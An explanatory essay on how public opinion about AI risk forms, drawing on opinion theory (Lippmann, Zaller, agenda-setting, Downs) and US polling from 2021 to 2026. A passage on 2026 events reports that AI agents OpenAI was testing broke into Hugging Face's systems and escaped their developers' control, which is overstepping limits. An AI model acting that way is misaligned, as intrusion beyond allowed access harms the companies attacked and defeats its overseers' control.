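# How Public Opinion About AI Risk Forms Through News, Social Platforms and Conversations with AI

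## What is public opinion about AI risk, and how do people form it?

Public opinion about AI risk is the distribution of views across a population about the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) might do. Researchers usually estimate it with surveys. The risks range from job loss, fraud and biased decisions to loss of human control over AI systems and existential risk, which is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Someone who tells a pollster that she worries about AI may have any of these in mind.

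Most people with views on AI risk have never studied AI. This is normal for public opinion, as voters also have views on wars, taxes and treaties they have not studied. Most of the concepts researchers use to study opinion about AI come from a century of work on opinion about those older subjects.

### A world out of sight

The American journalist Walter Lippmann opened *Public Opinion* (1922) with the story of an island where a few English, French and German people lived in 1914. The island had no telegraph cable, and a mail steamer came every sixty days. When it came in mid-September, the islanders learned that their countries had been at war for over six weeks, during which they had gone on treating one another as friends. Lippmann thought that everybody lives somewhat like this. The world that politics deals with is too big, complex and fleeting for anyone to know at first hand, so people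 respond to a picture of it that they have made themselves or taken from others. He called this picture a pseudo-environment, and pointed out that the actions people base on it take effect in the real world.

Walter Lippmann observed that when people cannot picture something, they picture something simpler in its place. His example was a small-town woman from a novel who could not imagine three million soldiers in France, so she imagined General Joffre and the Kaiser fighting a duel. Someone who tries to imagine a dangerous AI system has the same trouble, and may picture a robot from a film or the head of a famous company instead.

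AI risk is an extreme case of Lippmann's problem. The largest dangers lie in the future, so no news can yet show who is right. Experts disagree about how likely those dangers are, so a layperson can't simply adopt the expert view. She has to choose which expert to believe, usually without being able to follow the technical argument. Lippmann observed that people who act on a false picture of the world soon run into facts that contradict it, but a false picture that leads only to thoughts and feelings can last a long time. Most people's views on human extinction from AI, whichever way they lean, lead only to thoughts and feelings, so they can last a long time even if they are false.

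Lippmann's islanders had no contact with the war, but many people use AI every day. Someone who drafts emails with a chatbot (a conversational program that runs on a large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini) may treat that experience as evidence about AI's dangers. Direct experience can be good evidence about fraud or job loss. For example, someone who gets a phone call in a cloned copy of her son's voice has encountered the harm firsthand. But using a chatbot provides only weak evidence about loss of control. A chatbot that botches a sum may make the warnings sound silly, and one that writes a moving letter may make them sound plausible, but the user learns little from either about what later systems will do.

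### Awareness, belief, salience and second-order belief

Awareness is what a person has heard of. Belief is what she thinks is true, such as that AI will destroy more jobs than it creates. Salience is how important the issue is to her compared with others. A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe.

One person can have some of these without the others. A hospital receptionist, for example, might use a chatbot most days, have heard well-known scientists warn that AI could cause human extinction, and think they are probably right. Her awareness is high and her belief is strong. But if asked what the government should deal with first, she would name rent, waiting lists and her son's school, not AI. She has also never mentioned extinction at work because she assumes her colleagues would find it odd, though half of them privately share her worry. A pollster who asked only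 whether AI concerned her would count her as worried without learning that the worry affects neither her vote nor her conversation. Her brother, a freelance translator, might never have heard the argument about extinction but think about AI all day because his income is falling.

Survey researchers have covered these layers unevenly. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, drew on a database of 189 opinion studies from 2014 to 2023. Some 88% of the survey questions concerned what people know or believe about AI, 4% what they feel and 7% what they do. Many surveyors also assumed, without checking, that respondents were familiar with AI. The reviewers warn against inferring one of these from another, since a person who supports some use of AI may have no intention of using it, and a person who opposes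 it may never act on that politically. For second-order beliefs, they had to turn to climate research, which has measured both how many people support action and how many people think others support it. They suggest similar work for AI.

The research also has a gap in subject matter. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found many on medical, educational and security uses. The reviewers were surprised to find almost no empirical work on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities about as broad as a person's), which is the kind of system that much of the discussion of existential risk concerns. The research up to early 2025 is therefore a better guide to whether people trust a diagnostic tool than to what they think about the risk of AI causing human extinction.

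### From a message to a survey answer

The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that surveys do not simply record attitudes people already have. Magazinnik (2020) sets out the axioms and steps of his receive-accept-sample model in *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, a lecture for students at MIT. The model's basic unit is a "consideration", which Zaller and Feldman (1992) define in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* as a reason for favouring one side of an issue over the other.

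First, people receive messages. The more a person engages with an issue, the more messages about it she encounters and understands.

Next, she accepts some messages and rejects others. People resist messages that clash with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. Attentive people therefore hear more messages, but they also reject uncongenial ones that less informed people would generally accept. This resistance may be weak on AI. If no party has adopted a claim about AI, even an attentive listener has little reason to think it goes against her side.

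In the last step, sampling, a survey respondent answers a question by averaging the considerations that come to mind, rather than recalling an opinion she had already formed. The considerations she has thought about recently come to mind most easily.

Suppose a pollster asks Anna, a bookkeeper, whether AI will do more good or more harm. She has seven considerations in mind. Four favour AI, such as that it saves her time and that it helped her father understand a diagnosis. Three count against it, including that her firm has stopped hiring juniors. If each favourable consideration scores +1, each unfavourable one scores −1, and all are equally easy to recall, her average is (4 − 3)/7, or about +0.14. She answers "more good", without much conviction.

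Anna then hears a week of alarming news. She reads about a bank fraud that used cloned voices, and a scientist on the radio warns that people could lose control of AI systems. She accepts both. She also hears a speech against AI by a politician she dislikes, but she knows his politics and dismisses it. Now she has four considerations for AI and five against. If the two new ones count double because they are recent, the average becomes (4 − 3 − 4)/(4 + 3 + 4), or about −0.27, so she tells the surveyor "more harm".

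Anna still has all her old reasons. If news coverage fades and the two new considerations lose their extra weight, her average a month later is (4 − 5)/9, or about −0.11. If she also forgets the radio interview, it is zero. The numbers are made up and the doubling is arbitrary, but the example shows how polls can jump in the week of a scare and then fall part of the way back without anyone reconsidering anything. In practice, Anna would recall only a handful of her reasons at a time, so her answer could also differ between two days with no major AI news.

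Like the news, an interviewer can unintentionally influence people's answers by bringing certain considerations to mind. Zaller and Feldman cite a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans in one half of the sample were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. In the other half, who were first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, the figure was 73%. By the same logic, asking about voice-cloning fraud just before a general question about AI should make the answers more negative, while asking about cancer diagnosis should make them more positive.

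### Are there stable attitudes underneath?

Zaller and Feldman base their case partly on how often people change their answers. In January 1980, interviewers asked Americans about relations with Russia and the level of government services, and in June they asked the same people again. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% could have done so by chance.

Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that most people have steady attitudes, but their survey answers vary because the questions are vague. If that is right, averaging answers to several questions on one subject should cancel the noise and reveal the steady attitude. Freeder, Lenz and Turney tested this in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (2019), using an American panel study that questioned the same people several times from 1972 to 1976. Averaging answers to four economic questions raised the correlation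 between people's first and last answers from 0.43 to 0.61. But averaging also reduces any randomness in the opinions themselves, so the rise does not establish that Achen was right.

They therefore split the respondents by whether they knew where the presidential candidates stood. The correlation was 0.88 among people who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues, but only 0.36 among people who got all four wrong, even after the averaging. They conclude that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. They leave open whether knowing the party lines steadies people's opinions or people who already care learn the party lines.

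This is strong evidence that much of the instability comes from people's opinions rather than from the questionnaire. It also suggests that the two camps are each right about different people. Where the parties have not taken clear and opposite positions on AI, people have no party line to learn, so their answers about AI will probably shift with events and wording more than their answers about tax do.

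People's worry about AI may still be real. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, defended the core of his model but conceded that his book had exaggerated how far political leaders shape opinion. He had neglected "latent" opinion, which polls may miss and which can surface later. President Kennedy believed in 1963 that voters would throw him out if South Vietnam fell to communism. Polls at the time showed no commitment that deep, but Zaller thinks Kennedy may well have been right. Conversely, Zaller cites work by Gabriel Lenz, who found that partisans adopt their leaders' positions in surveys and then give them little weight when they vote. A survey answer about AI risk could therefore overstate concern, if people are repeating a common view they care little about, or understate it, if they have a latent fear that would matter a great deal after an accident.

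### Agenda-setting and framing

Agenda-setting is the effect by which heavy coverage makes an issue seem more important. A person can come to rank AI higher among the country's problems without believing anything new about it. The classic study is McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, "What are you most concerned about these days?" and compared the answers with the issues in the news. Voters appeared to learn how much an issue mattered in direct proportion to the media's emphasis on it. McCombs and Shaw thought that readers judge an issue's importance by how much information a news story contains and where editors place it.

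A match like that suggests agenda-setting but doesn't prove it, because editors and voters may both be reacting to the same events. The evidence would be stronger if coverage of AI rose first and the share of people who name AI as a top problem rose afterwards, with a larger rise among those who follow the news. A survey experiment, in which researchers show randomly chosen respondents different material and compare their answers, would be better still. If people who read AI stories for a week moved AI up their list of concerns, and people who read about something else did not, that would be agenda-setting, whether or not the readers had become more afraid.

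Framing is the effect of presenting an issue under one aspect rather than another, such as danger rather than progress. To test for it, researchers hold the facts constant. A random half of the respondents reads about a new AI system as a medical advance, the other half reads the same facts presented as a step towards losing human control, and the researchers compare the two groups' support for regulation. If one version contains an extra fact, such as a failed safety test, any difference in the answers may come from that fact rather than the frame. The boundary between framing and agenda-setting is not perfectly sharp. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how scholars moved from asking which issues the media make prominent to asking which attributes of an issue they make prominent, which is close to framing.

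### Where the messages come from

Biały and colleagues hold that people form their views of AI partly by encountering particular applications and partly from media and political narratives. Personal use differs from the other routes because people learn firsthand that a chatbot invented a reference or saved them an afternoon. This experience mostly informs their views of today's AI, so they depend on other people for anything about loss of control or extinction.

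Through the news, people learn about the claims of scientists, companies and politicians they will never meet, after reporters have chosen which claims to include. Friends and colleagues pass the news on with their own interpretations, and some of them, known as opinion leaders, have more influence than others. Social platforms show news alongside strangers' reactions, which influence users' beliefs about what other people think (second-order beliefs). Many people first encountered AI in fiction, such as films about murderous machines, long before they read a news report about a language model, and Dreksler and colleagues note studies in which respondents associated AI with robots.

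Chatbots are the newest way people form opinions about AI risk. A worried person can ask one whether AI will take her job or end the human race and get a fluent answer to her exact question within seconds. But the chatbot is itself an AI product, and the company that makes it has a stake in what she concludes.

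## What do people think about AI risk, and when has opinion moved?

Surveys are the best evidence of what people now think about AI after all these messages. Most Americans worry about it, and more of them worry than in 2021. Surprisingly, American opinion turned against AI well before the summer of 2026, when AI agents hacked into a company's network, and it seems to have moved very little afterwards.

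### Five years of polls

Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. In 2026, another 37% were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the increase in concern came in the first two years. Concern kept rising among adults under 30, and in 2026 a majority of them (55%) were more concerned than excited for the first time.

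Pew has changed its question slightly since 2021. Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that the 2021 survey asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and first explained that they learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. That harmless-sounding description may have lowered concern in 2021 and exaggerated the later rise. It probably doesn't explain the whole 15-point rise, since concern among young people kept rising for years afterwards.

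*Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports results from Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

The share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It was 53% in a second Quinnipiac release six months later, also titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

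Two pollsters have repeated questions about existential risk. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans who were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June. It also found that the share who expected AI to affect society for the worse rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Reuters/Ipsos asked whether AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. In October 2026, 62% of voters agreed, roughly the same share as in August 2025, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

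| Pollster | View | Earlier | Latest | Latest sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021) | 52% (June 2026) | 3,488 adults |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026) | 3,270 adults |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | 1,397 adults |
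| YouGov | Concerned about AI ending the human race | 37% (March 2025) | 43% (June 2025) | 1,112 adult citizens |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | about 62% (August 2025) | 62% (October 2026) | 3,526 registered voters |

Pollsters question only a sample of the population, so some of this movement is chance. Chance alone rarely moves a result further from the true figure than the poll's margin of error. The margin on a change between two polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Quinnipiac's margin in March 2026 was 3.3 points. If its margin in April 2025 was about the same, the margin on the change is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or about 4.7 points, so a rise of 11 points is almost certainly real. YouGov's margin was about 4 points, which makes the margin on a change about 5.7 points, and the six-point rise in fear of extinction only just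 exceeds it.

Fear of job loss has grown too. Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Fewer people fear for their own jobs. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports for Gallup that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. In YouGov's polls, the share of workers who feared that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours stayed at about 35% from July 2023 to June 2025, so if Gallup is right, the increase in personal fear is recent.

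The United States is one of the more worried countries, so trends in American opinion can't be assumed to hold elsewhere. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with a median of 34% across all the countries and 16% in South Korea.

### What difference does the wording make?

Roser distrusts single surveys, so he compared five that recruit people at random. He left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join. In one opt-in poll he cites, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, so its figures on human extinction deserve a little more doubt than the others, even though it weights its results to match the population.

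Two of Roser's five surveys have not been discussed here yet. The University of Pennsylvania ran one, which appears in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ipsos ran the other, polling 2,545 adults for ABC News and The Washington Post. The Pulse of NH reports the results in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Survey (2026) | Question | Negative | Positive | In the middle |
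|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Concerned or excited about AI in daily life? | 52% | 9% | 37% |
| Gallup, May | More harm or more good? | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Impact on the US over the next 10 years? | 39% | 18% | 35% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | More harm or more good in day-to-day life? | 55% | 34% | not offered |
| Ipsos, October (The Pulse of NH) | Good or bad for society? | 57% | 42% | not offered |

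Roser's main point, that more people are negative than positive, holds in all five polls, but the size of the lead depends heavily on the question. Pew found almost six worried people for every excited one, while Ipsos found fewer than three critics for every two supporters. Campaigners against AI and AI companies can therefore each quote the poll that better suits their case.

Most of the difference seems to come from whether the poll offered a middle answer. Gallup and Quinnipiac both asked about harm and good, but only Gallup let people answer that the two were equal. Quinnipiac's negative share was 16 points higher than Gallup's, and its positive share was 25 points higher. This suggests that many people in the middle lean positive when they have to choose. The comparison is rough, because Gallup asked online about AI in general and Quinnipiac asked by telephone about people's daily lives.

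Answers about human extinction vary even more. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Around the same time, 62% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could put the future of humankind at risk. Two weeks later, only 33% of Americans told Ipsos there was a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI.

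These results are compatible. Someone who thinks AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone could reasonably be "somewhat concerned", agree that it "could" happen, and still not call the risk high. Roser takes Quinnipiac's 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to human survival. That is a fair reading if the risk can be small, but it doesn't mean most Americans expect a catastrophe. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% were "very concerned", close to the 33% who saw a high risk in the Ipsos poll. About a third of Americans seem to take extinction very seriously, and another third or so think it is possible but worry about it less.

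Wording also affects how well informed the public appears. Gallup reports that 70% of Americans call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 45% said they knew a great deal or a good amount about it. Neither pollster tested what people knew. Nearly everyone has heard of AI, and only 5% told Annenberg in the summer of 2026 that they had heard, read or seen nothing about it.

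### Which harms worry people most?

Americans worry more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. The poll followed weeks of news about agents that had escaped their developers' control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, reports that most people feared AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more feared human misuse.

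In the October Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it, and 54% that economic inequality would grow. The figure for extinction was the lowest of these, at 33%. These figures are hard to compare directly, because someone who thinks extinction is unlikely may still consider it the most important danger the poll asked about.

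Answers to a general question about AI also don't show what people expect in particular areas. Annenberg asked about 13 of them. For medical research, 57% expected a positive impact and 16% a negative one, while for privacy and data security only 6% expected a positive impact and 69% a negative one. The same person can be optimistic about medical research and pessimistic about privacy, and her answer to a general question will depend on which she thinks of first, much as in Zaller's model.

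People are also more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than on themselves. In the Ipsos poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, while 49% said it was bad for them personally and 50% said it was good for them. Quinnipiac found in March that 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned about their own jobs. Both beliefs could be accurate if the losses fall on a minority of workers. Or people may judge their own lives from experience and society from the news, but these polls can't distinguish between the two explanations.

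### Party, age and use

Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do, and the gap is widest for strong concern. Pew found that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI, but 89% and 78% were at least somewhat concerned. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans think AI's risks are "very serious".

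Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think AI is developing too quickly, but majorities of both parties think so. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a late September poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held this view. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control.

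This may change, because President Trump has now called warnings about AI a "hoax". If Zaller is right, attentive Republicans should become less worried as they learn of his view. But Republicans have not followed Trump on the data centres that run AI. He strongly supports building them, yet Annenberg found that the share of Republicans who opposed new ones in their area rose from 39% in February and March 2026 to 54% in June and July. A data centre can raise a household's electricity bill, and voters can decide whether that bothers them without guidance from a party leader.

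Young Americans used to be less negative about AI than other Americans, but in several surveys they are now more negative. In Gallup's surveys, the share of people under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The 2026 figure for all adults was 39%. Annenberg found that 47% of the youngest group expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. Age matters less for concern about AI in general. Quinnipiac found that 35% of Generation Z (born 1997 to 2008) and 39% of baby boomers were very concerned. But 81% of Generation Z expected fewer job opportunities, a higher share than in any older generation.

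Frequent users of AI are more positive about it than people who don't use it. Annenberg found that among people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 29% expected it to have a positive impact on the country and 29% a negative one. Among people who had not used AI that month, 9% expected a positive impact and 54% a negative one. According to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on an American survey by Chapman University, 46% of weekly users were afraid that AI would harm the political process, compared with 55% of people who never used it.

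People who dislike AI avoid it, which would make users less worried than non-users even if using AI had no effect on worry. Worry has also risen as use has grown, which fits badly with the idea that use reduces worry. Quinnipiac found that between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, while the share who expected more harm than good from AI rose from 44% to 55%. People under 30 also use AI more than people over 65 do but expect worse from it.

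People who are more familiar with AI can be more relaxed or more worried about it, depending on whether a pollster measures familiarity by use or by claimed knowledge. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

### Does AI affect how people vote?

All the figures so far come from questions that mention AI, which prompt people to think about it. They measure concern, which may have little to do with salience, or how much AI matters to people compared with other issues. The hospital receptionist, for example, is concerned about AI but cares more about her rent.

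A better measure of salience is an open question that lets people name any problem. Gallup has asked Americans for decades to name the country's most important problem. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) describes the answers from August 2026 as mainly about the economy and the government itself. AI doesn't feature in that account, although a large majority of Americans said in other polls at the time that AI concerned them.

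Chapman University's yearly survey of fears seems to rank AI much higher. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* reports that 51.9% of Americans were afraid of AI harming the political process and 49.7% were afraid of it hurting the economy, which put these fears third and seventh on the list. But 2026 was the first year the researchers asked about AI, so it could not have made the list before. Respondents rated fears that the researchers supplied, and the margin of error was large enough that the order from third to tenth place means little. The result is good evidence that the fear is common, but not that it troubles people much in daily life.

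Votes would be stronger evidence, and the American midterm elections of November 2026 provided some. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centres helped shape key races. Political groups that favoured faster AI development spent heavily and won little. In exit polls cited in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), big majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their own communities. These polls are strong evidence of what voters thought about data centres, but they don't establish how many chose a candidate for that reason.

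Opposition to data centres is also a poor measure of concern about AI risk, because a voter could easily vote against a data centre over her electricity bill and still like using a chatbot. In March, Quinnipiac gave opponents three possible reasons for their opposition, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. None of these was about AI itself, so the poll didn't measure how many people also opposed data centres because they feared job loss or loss of control.

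Neither major party had a clear lead in public trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Someone who cares greatly about AI but trusts neither party on it has no obvious candidate to support. If concern about AI changes few votes, this may be part of the reason, along with the issue's low salience.

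### Did the warnings of 2023 change minds?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May, leading scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Both received extensive news coverage.

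The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. Nearly all of the increase since 2021 came in those eight months.

But millions of people also first tried ChatGPT during those eight months, after OpenAI released it at the end of November 2022. Teachers found chatbot-written essays in students' homework, and businesses began to talk about replacing staff. Polls taken only at the beginning and end of the period can't show how much of the increase came from the warnings and how much from ChatGPT. Weekly surveys of the same people that spring could have shown whether there was a jump in the days after each statement. A survey experiment could also have isolated the effect of a warning.

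The later trends suggest that at least some of the alarm faded, although the two main series disagree. Gallup's share who thought AI did more harm than good fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025. Pew's share who felt more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in both 2023 and 2026. The different questions may explain this, because someone who decides that AI does equal amounts of harm and good leaves Gallup's negative group but can still feel more concerned than excited.

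### Did the events of 2026?

The news about AI was much worse in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and detailed reports on the attack followed in August. In September, a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill all humans. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for the industry to slow down.

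In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 69% of Americans had followed the calls for a slowdown. But only 39% thought AI had a negative impact on society, up from 36% a month earlier.

Whether a three-point rise is more than chance depends on the sample sizes. The October Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,506 adults had a margin of error of 2 points. If both polls had that margin, the margin on the change would be about 2.8 points, just under the three-point rise. If each poll had about 1,000 people and a margin of around 3 points, the margin on the change would be about 4.2 points, well above the rise. Rounding adds more doubt, since a change from 36% to 39% could be anything from two to four points. The rise may be real, but these two numbers are weak evidence for it.

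Even if the 3-point rise in the negative share is real, it would be small. If all of it came from the 69% who had followed the news that some of the most powerful people in AI were asking for a slowdown, the negative share among them would have risen by about 4.3 points (3 ÷ 0.69), a net change of about four people in every 100.

Other polls make a large shift look unlikely. Quinnipiac asked about harm and good in March, before all these events, and again in September, in the middle of them, and the negative share fell from 55% to 53%. If both samples had the same margin of error, the true change is between a fall of about seven points and a rise of about three. These results don't rule out the small increase that Reuters/Ipsos found, but they more or less rule out anything like the 14-point shift of 2023. The Reuters/Ipsos question about humankind's future matters more because it concerns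 the danger that the warnings were about. Responses to it were about the same in October 2026 as in August 2025, long before the attack.

YouGov, by contrast, polled Americans from 18 to 21 September and concluded that concerns were rising quickly. Its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes growing worry after a week of warnings about AI. These polls may have caught a short jump that the other series missed, or YouGov's questions may pick up changes that a question about harm and good does not. Someone who already thought AI would do more harm than good would give the same answer to that question even after becoming more worried.

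That last point may explain much of the difference between 2023 and 2026. In 2022, most people had thought little about AI, so a few frightening stories made up a large part of what they knew. By 2026, they had years of stories and personal experience. In Zaller's terms, adding two considerations to five changes their average much more than adding two to fifty. Many of the people most open to the warnings were also already worried. Quinnipiac found in March that 80% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI.

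Most of the recent shift toward negative views had happened by then. Quinnipiac's 11-point rise in expected harm came between April 2025 and March 2026, and Gallup's eight-point rise came between its 2025 survey and May 2026. YouGov's polls had already recorded a 13-point rise in negative expectations by June 2025. No single event stands out as the cause, but growing fear about jobs seems a more likely explanation than any warning. The share of people expecting fewer job opportunities in Quinnipiac's polls rose by 14 points over the same period as the rise in expected harm.

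Opinion on narrower questions has moved faster. Annenberg surveyed the same 1,241 people in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country hardly changed, going from 42% to 39%, but opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, far beyond the margin of error. Reuters/Ipsos found a similar contrast. Between August 2025 and October 2026, the share of voters who believed AI could endanger humankind stayed about the same, while opposition to the government using AI to choose targets for military strikes rose from 49% to 57%.

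The Annenberg study also gives some idea of how settled people's views are. The correlation between a person's two answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that people kept the same order from most positive to most negative. People's views are far from random, but many people changed their answers within four months, and their changes cancelled out. The correlation for data centres was lower, at 0.55, as expected for an issue many people had only just begun to think about.

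### How long does alarm last?

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the American economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which public concern about a problem rises and fades in five stages. At first, experts worry about the problem but the public takes little notice. Then a dramatic event alarms people, and they enthusiastically demand a solution. Gradually they realise how much a solution would cost, and that many people benefit from whatever is causing the problem. Interest then declines as people become discouraged or bored, or would rather not think about the problem, and another issue takes over. In the last stage, the problem gets little attention, though more than it did before the alarm, and interest in it can revive.

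Terrorism followed this course in the United States. According to GZERO Media, 46% of Americans in Gallup's polling named it as their top concern in the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and less than 1% did in August 2026. Terrorism had stopped being the first thing people thought of, but few can have decided that it was harmless.

The AI polls are a poor test of Downs's issue-attention cycle because his theory is about attention and they mostly measure belief. Gallup's results resemble the cycle, with concern high after ChatGPT and the warnings in 2023, then falling, and recovering by 2026. Pew's results don't, because concern rose in 2023 and stayed high. Both patterns could be true if people kept the belief they had formed in 2023 but thought about it less often, though only regular measures of salience could confirm that.

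It is too early to tell whether the alarm of 2026 will fade. The Ipsos poll of 9 to 13 October found that 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, so opinion was still negative a month after Amodei's essay. But that poll asked a different question from the Reuters/Ipsos polls, in which belief rose from 36% to 39%, so it can't show whether the three-point rise lasted. Belief also rose so little that it has little room to fall back. If Downs is right, the decline will show up as fewer people naming AI when pollsters ask for the country's biggest problem.

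Americans' views on AI policy in the autumn of 2026 look much like his second stage. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% thought it important to set guardrails for AI, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. There were already signs of the third stage, when people start to consider what they would have to give up. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI altogether, because they expected medical discoveries from it and wanted the United States to develop it faster than China.

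Downs thought that a problem was likely to go through the whole cycle if most people didn't suffer much from it, the arrangements that caused it benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and it wasn't exciting enough to hold the public's attention. AI clearly meets the second condition, but for now it doesn't meet the third, because each new system or accident gives reporters another story.

Whether most people suffer from AI depends on the risk. Hardly anyone has yet been hurt by a loss of control over AI, and there are no smaller examples of human extinction for people to see. If that danger stays out of sight, attention to it could fade as attention to terrorism did, even if the danger grows. By contrast, people who lose jobs or pay higher electricity bills are reminded of the harm every month. Downs similarly expected concern about pollution to fade more slowly than concern about other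 problems, because people could see pollution and it threatened almost everyone.

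## What do the news media say about AI risk, and whose views do they carry?

For decades, most news about AI was positive. When journalists do report harm from AI, they write far more about jobs, deception and privacy than about human extinction.

### From 1986 to ChatGPT

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million articles that *The New York Times* published between 1986 and 2016. They found over 8,000 paragraphs mentioning AI or robots and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers rated how pessimistic or optimistic each paragraph was about AI and ticked any hopes or fears on a fixed list that it expressed.

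Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Coverage shrank after 1987, during a slump in the field known as an "AI winter", and grew sharply from late 2009. Worry that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988 and had faded by the 2010s. By then, fear for jobs had grown, and the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control had more than tripled since the 1980s.

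Loss of control was still a rare subject, with only 231 mentions in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz reached that count with a lenient rule, accepting a label if one of the three workers chose it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Requiring two votes would have removed the errors but missed about 40% of the real cases.

AI coverage in five American newspapers grew and became somewhat more negative between 2009 and 2018, according to *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019). But the elite American press still leaned positive just before ChatGPT's release. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed 208 articles about AI published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. About 46% emphasised benefits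 and 37% emphasised costs. The most common cost, mentioned in 53% of the articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. Five articles mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

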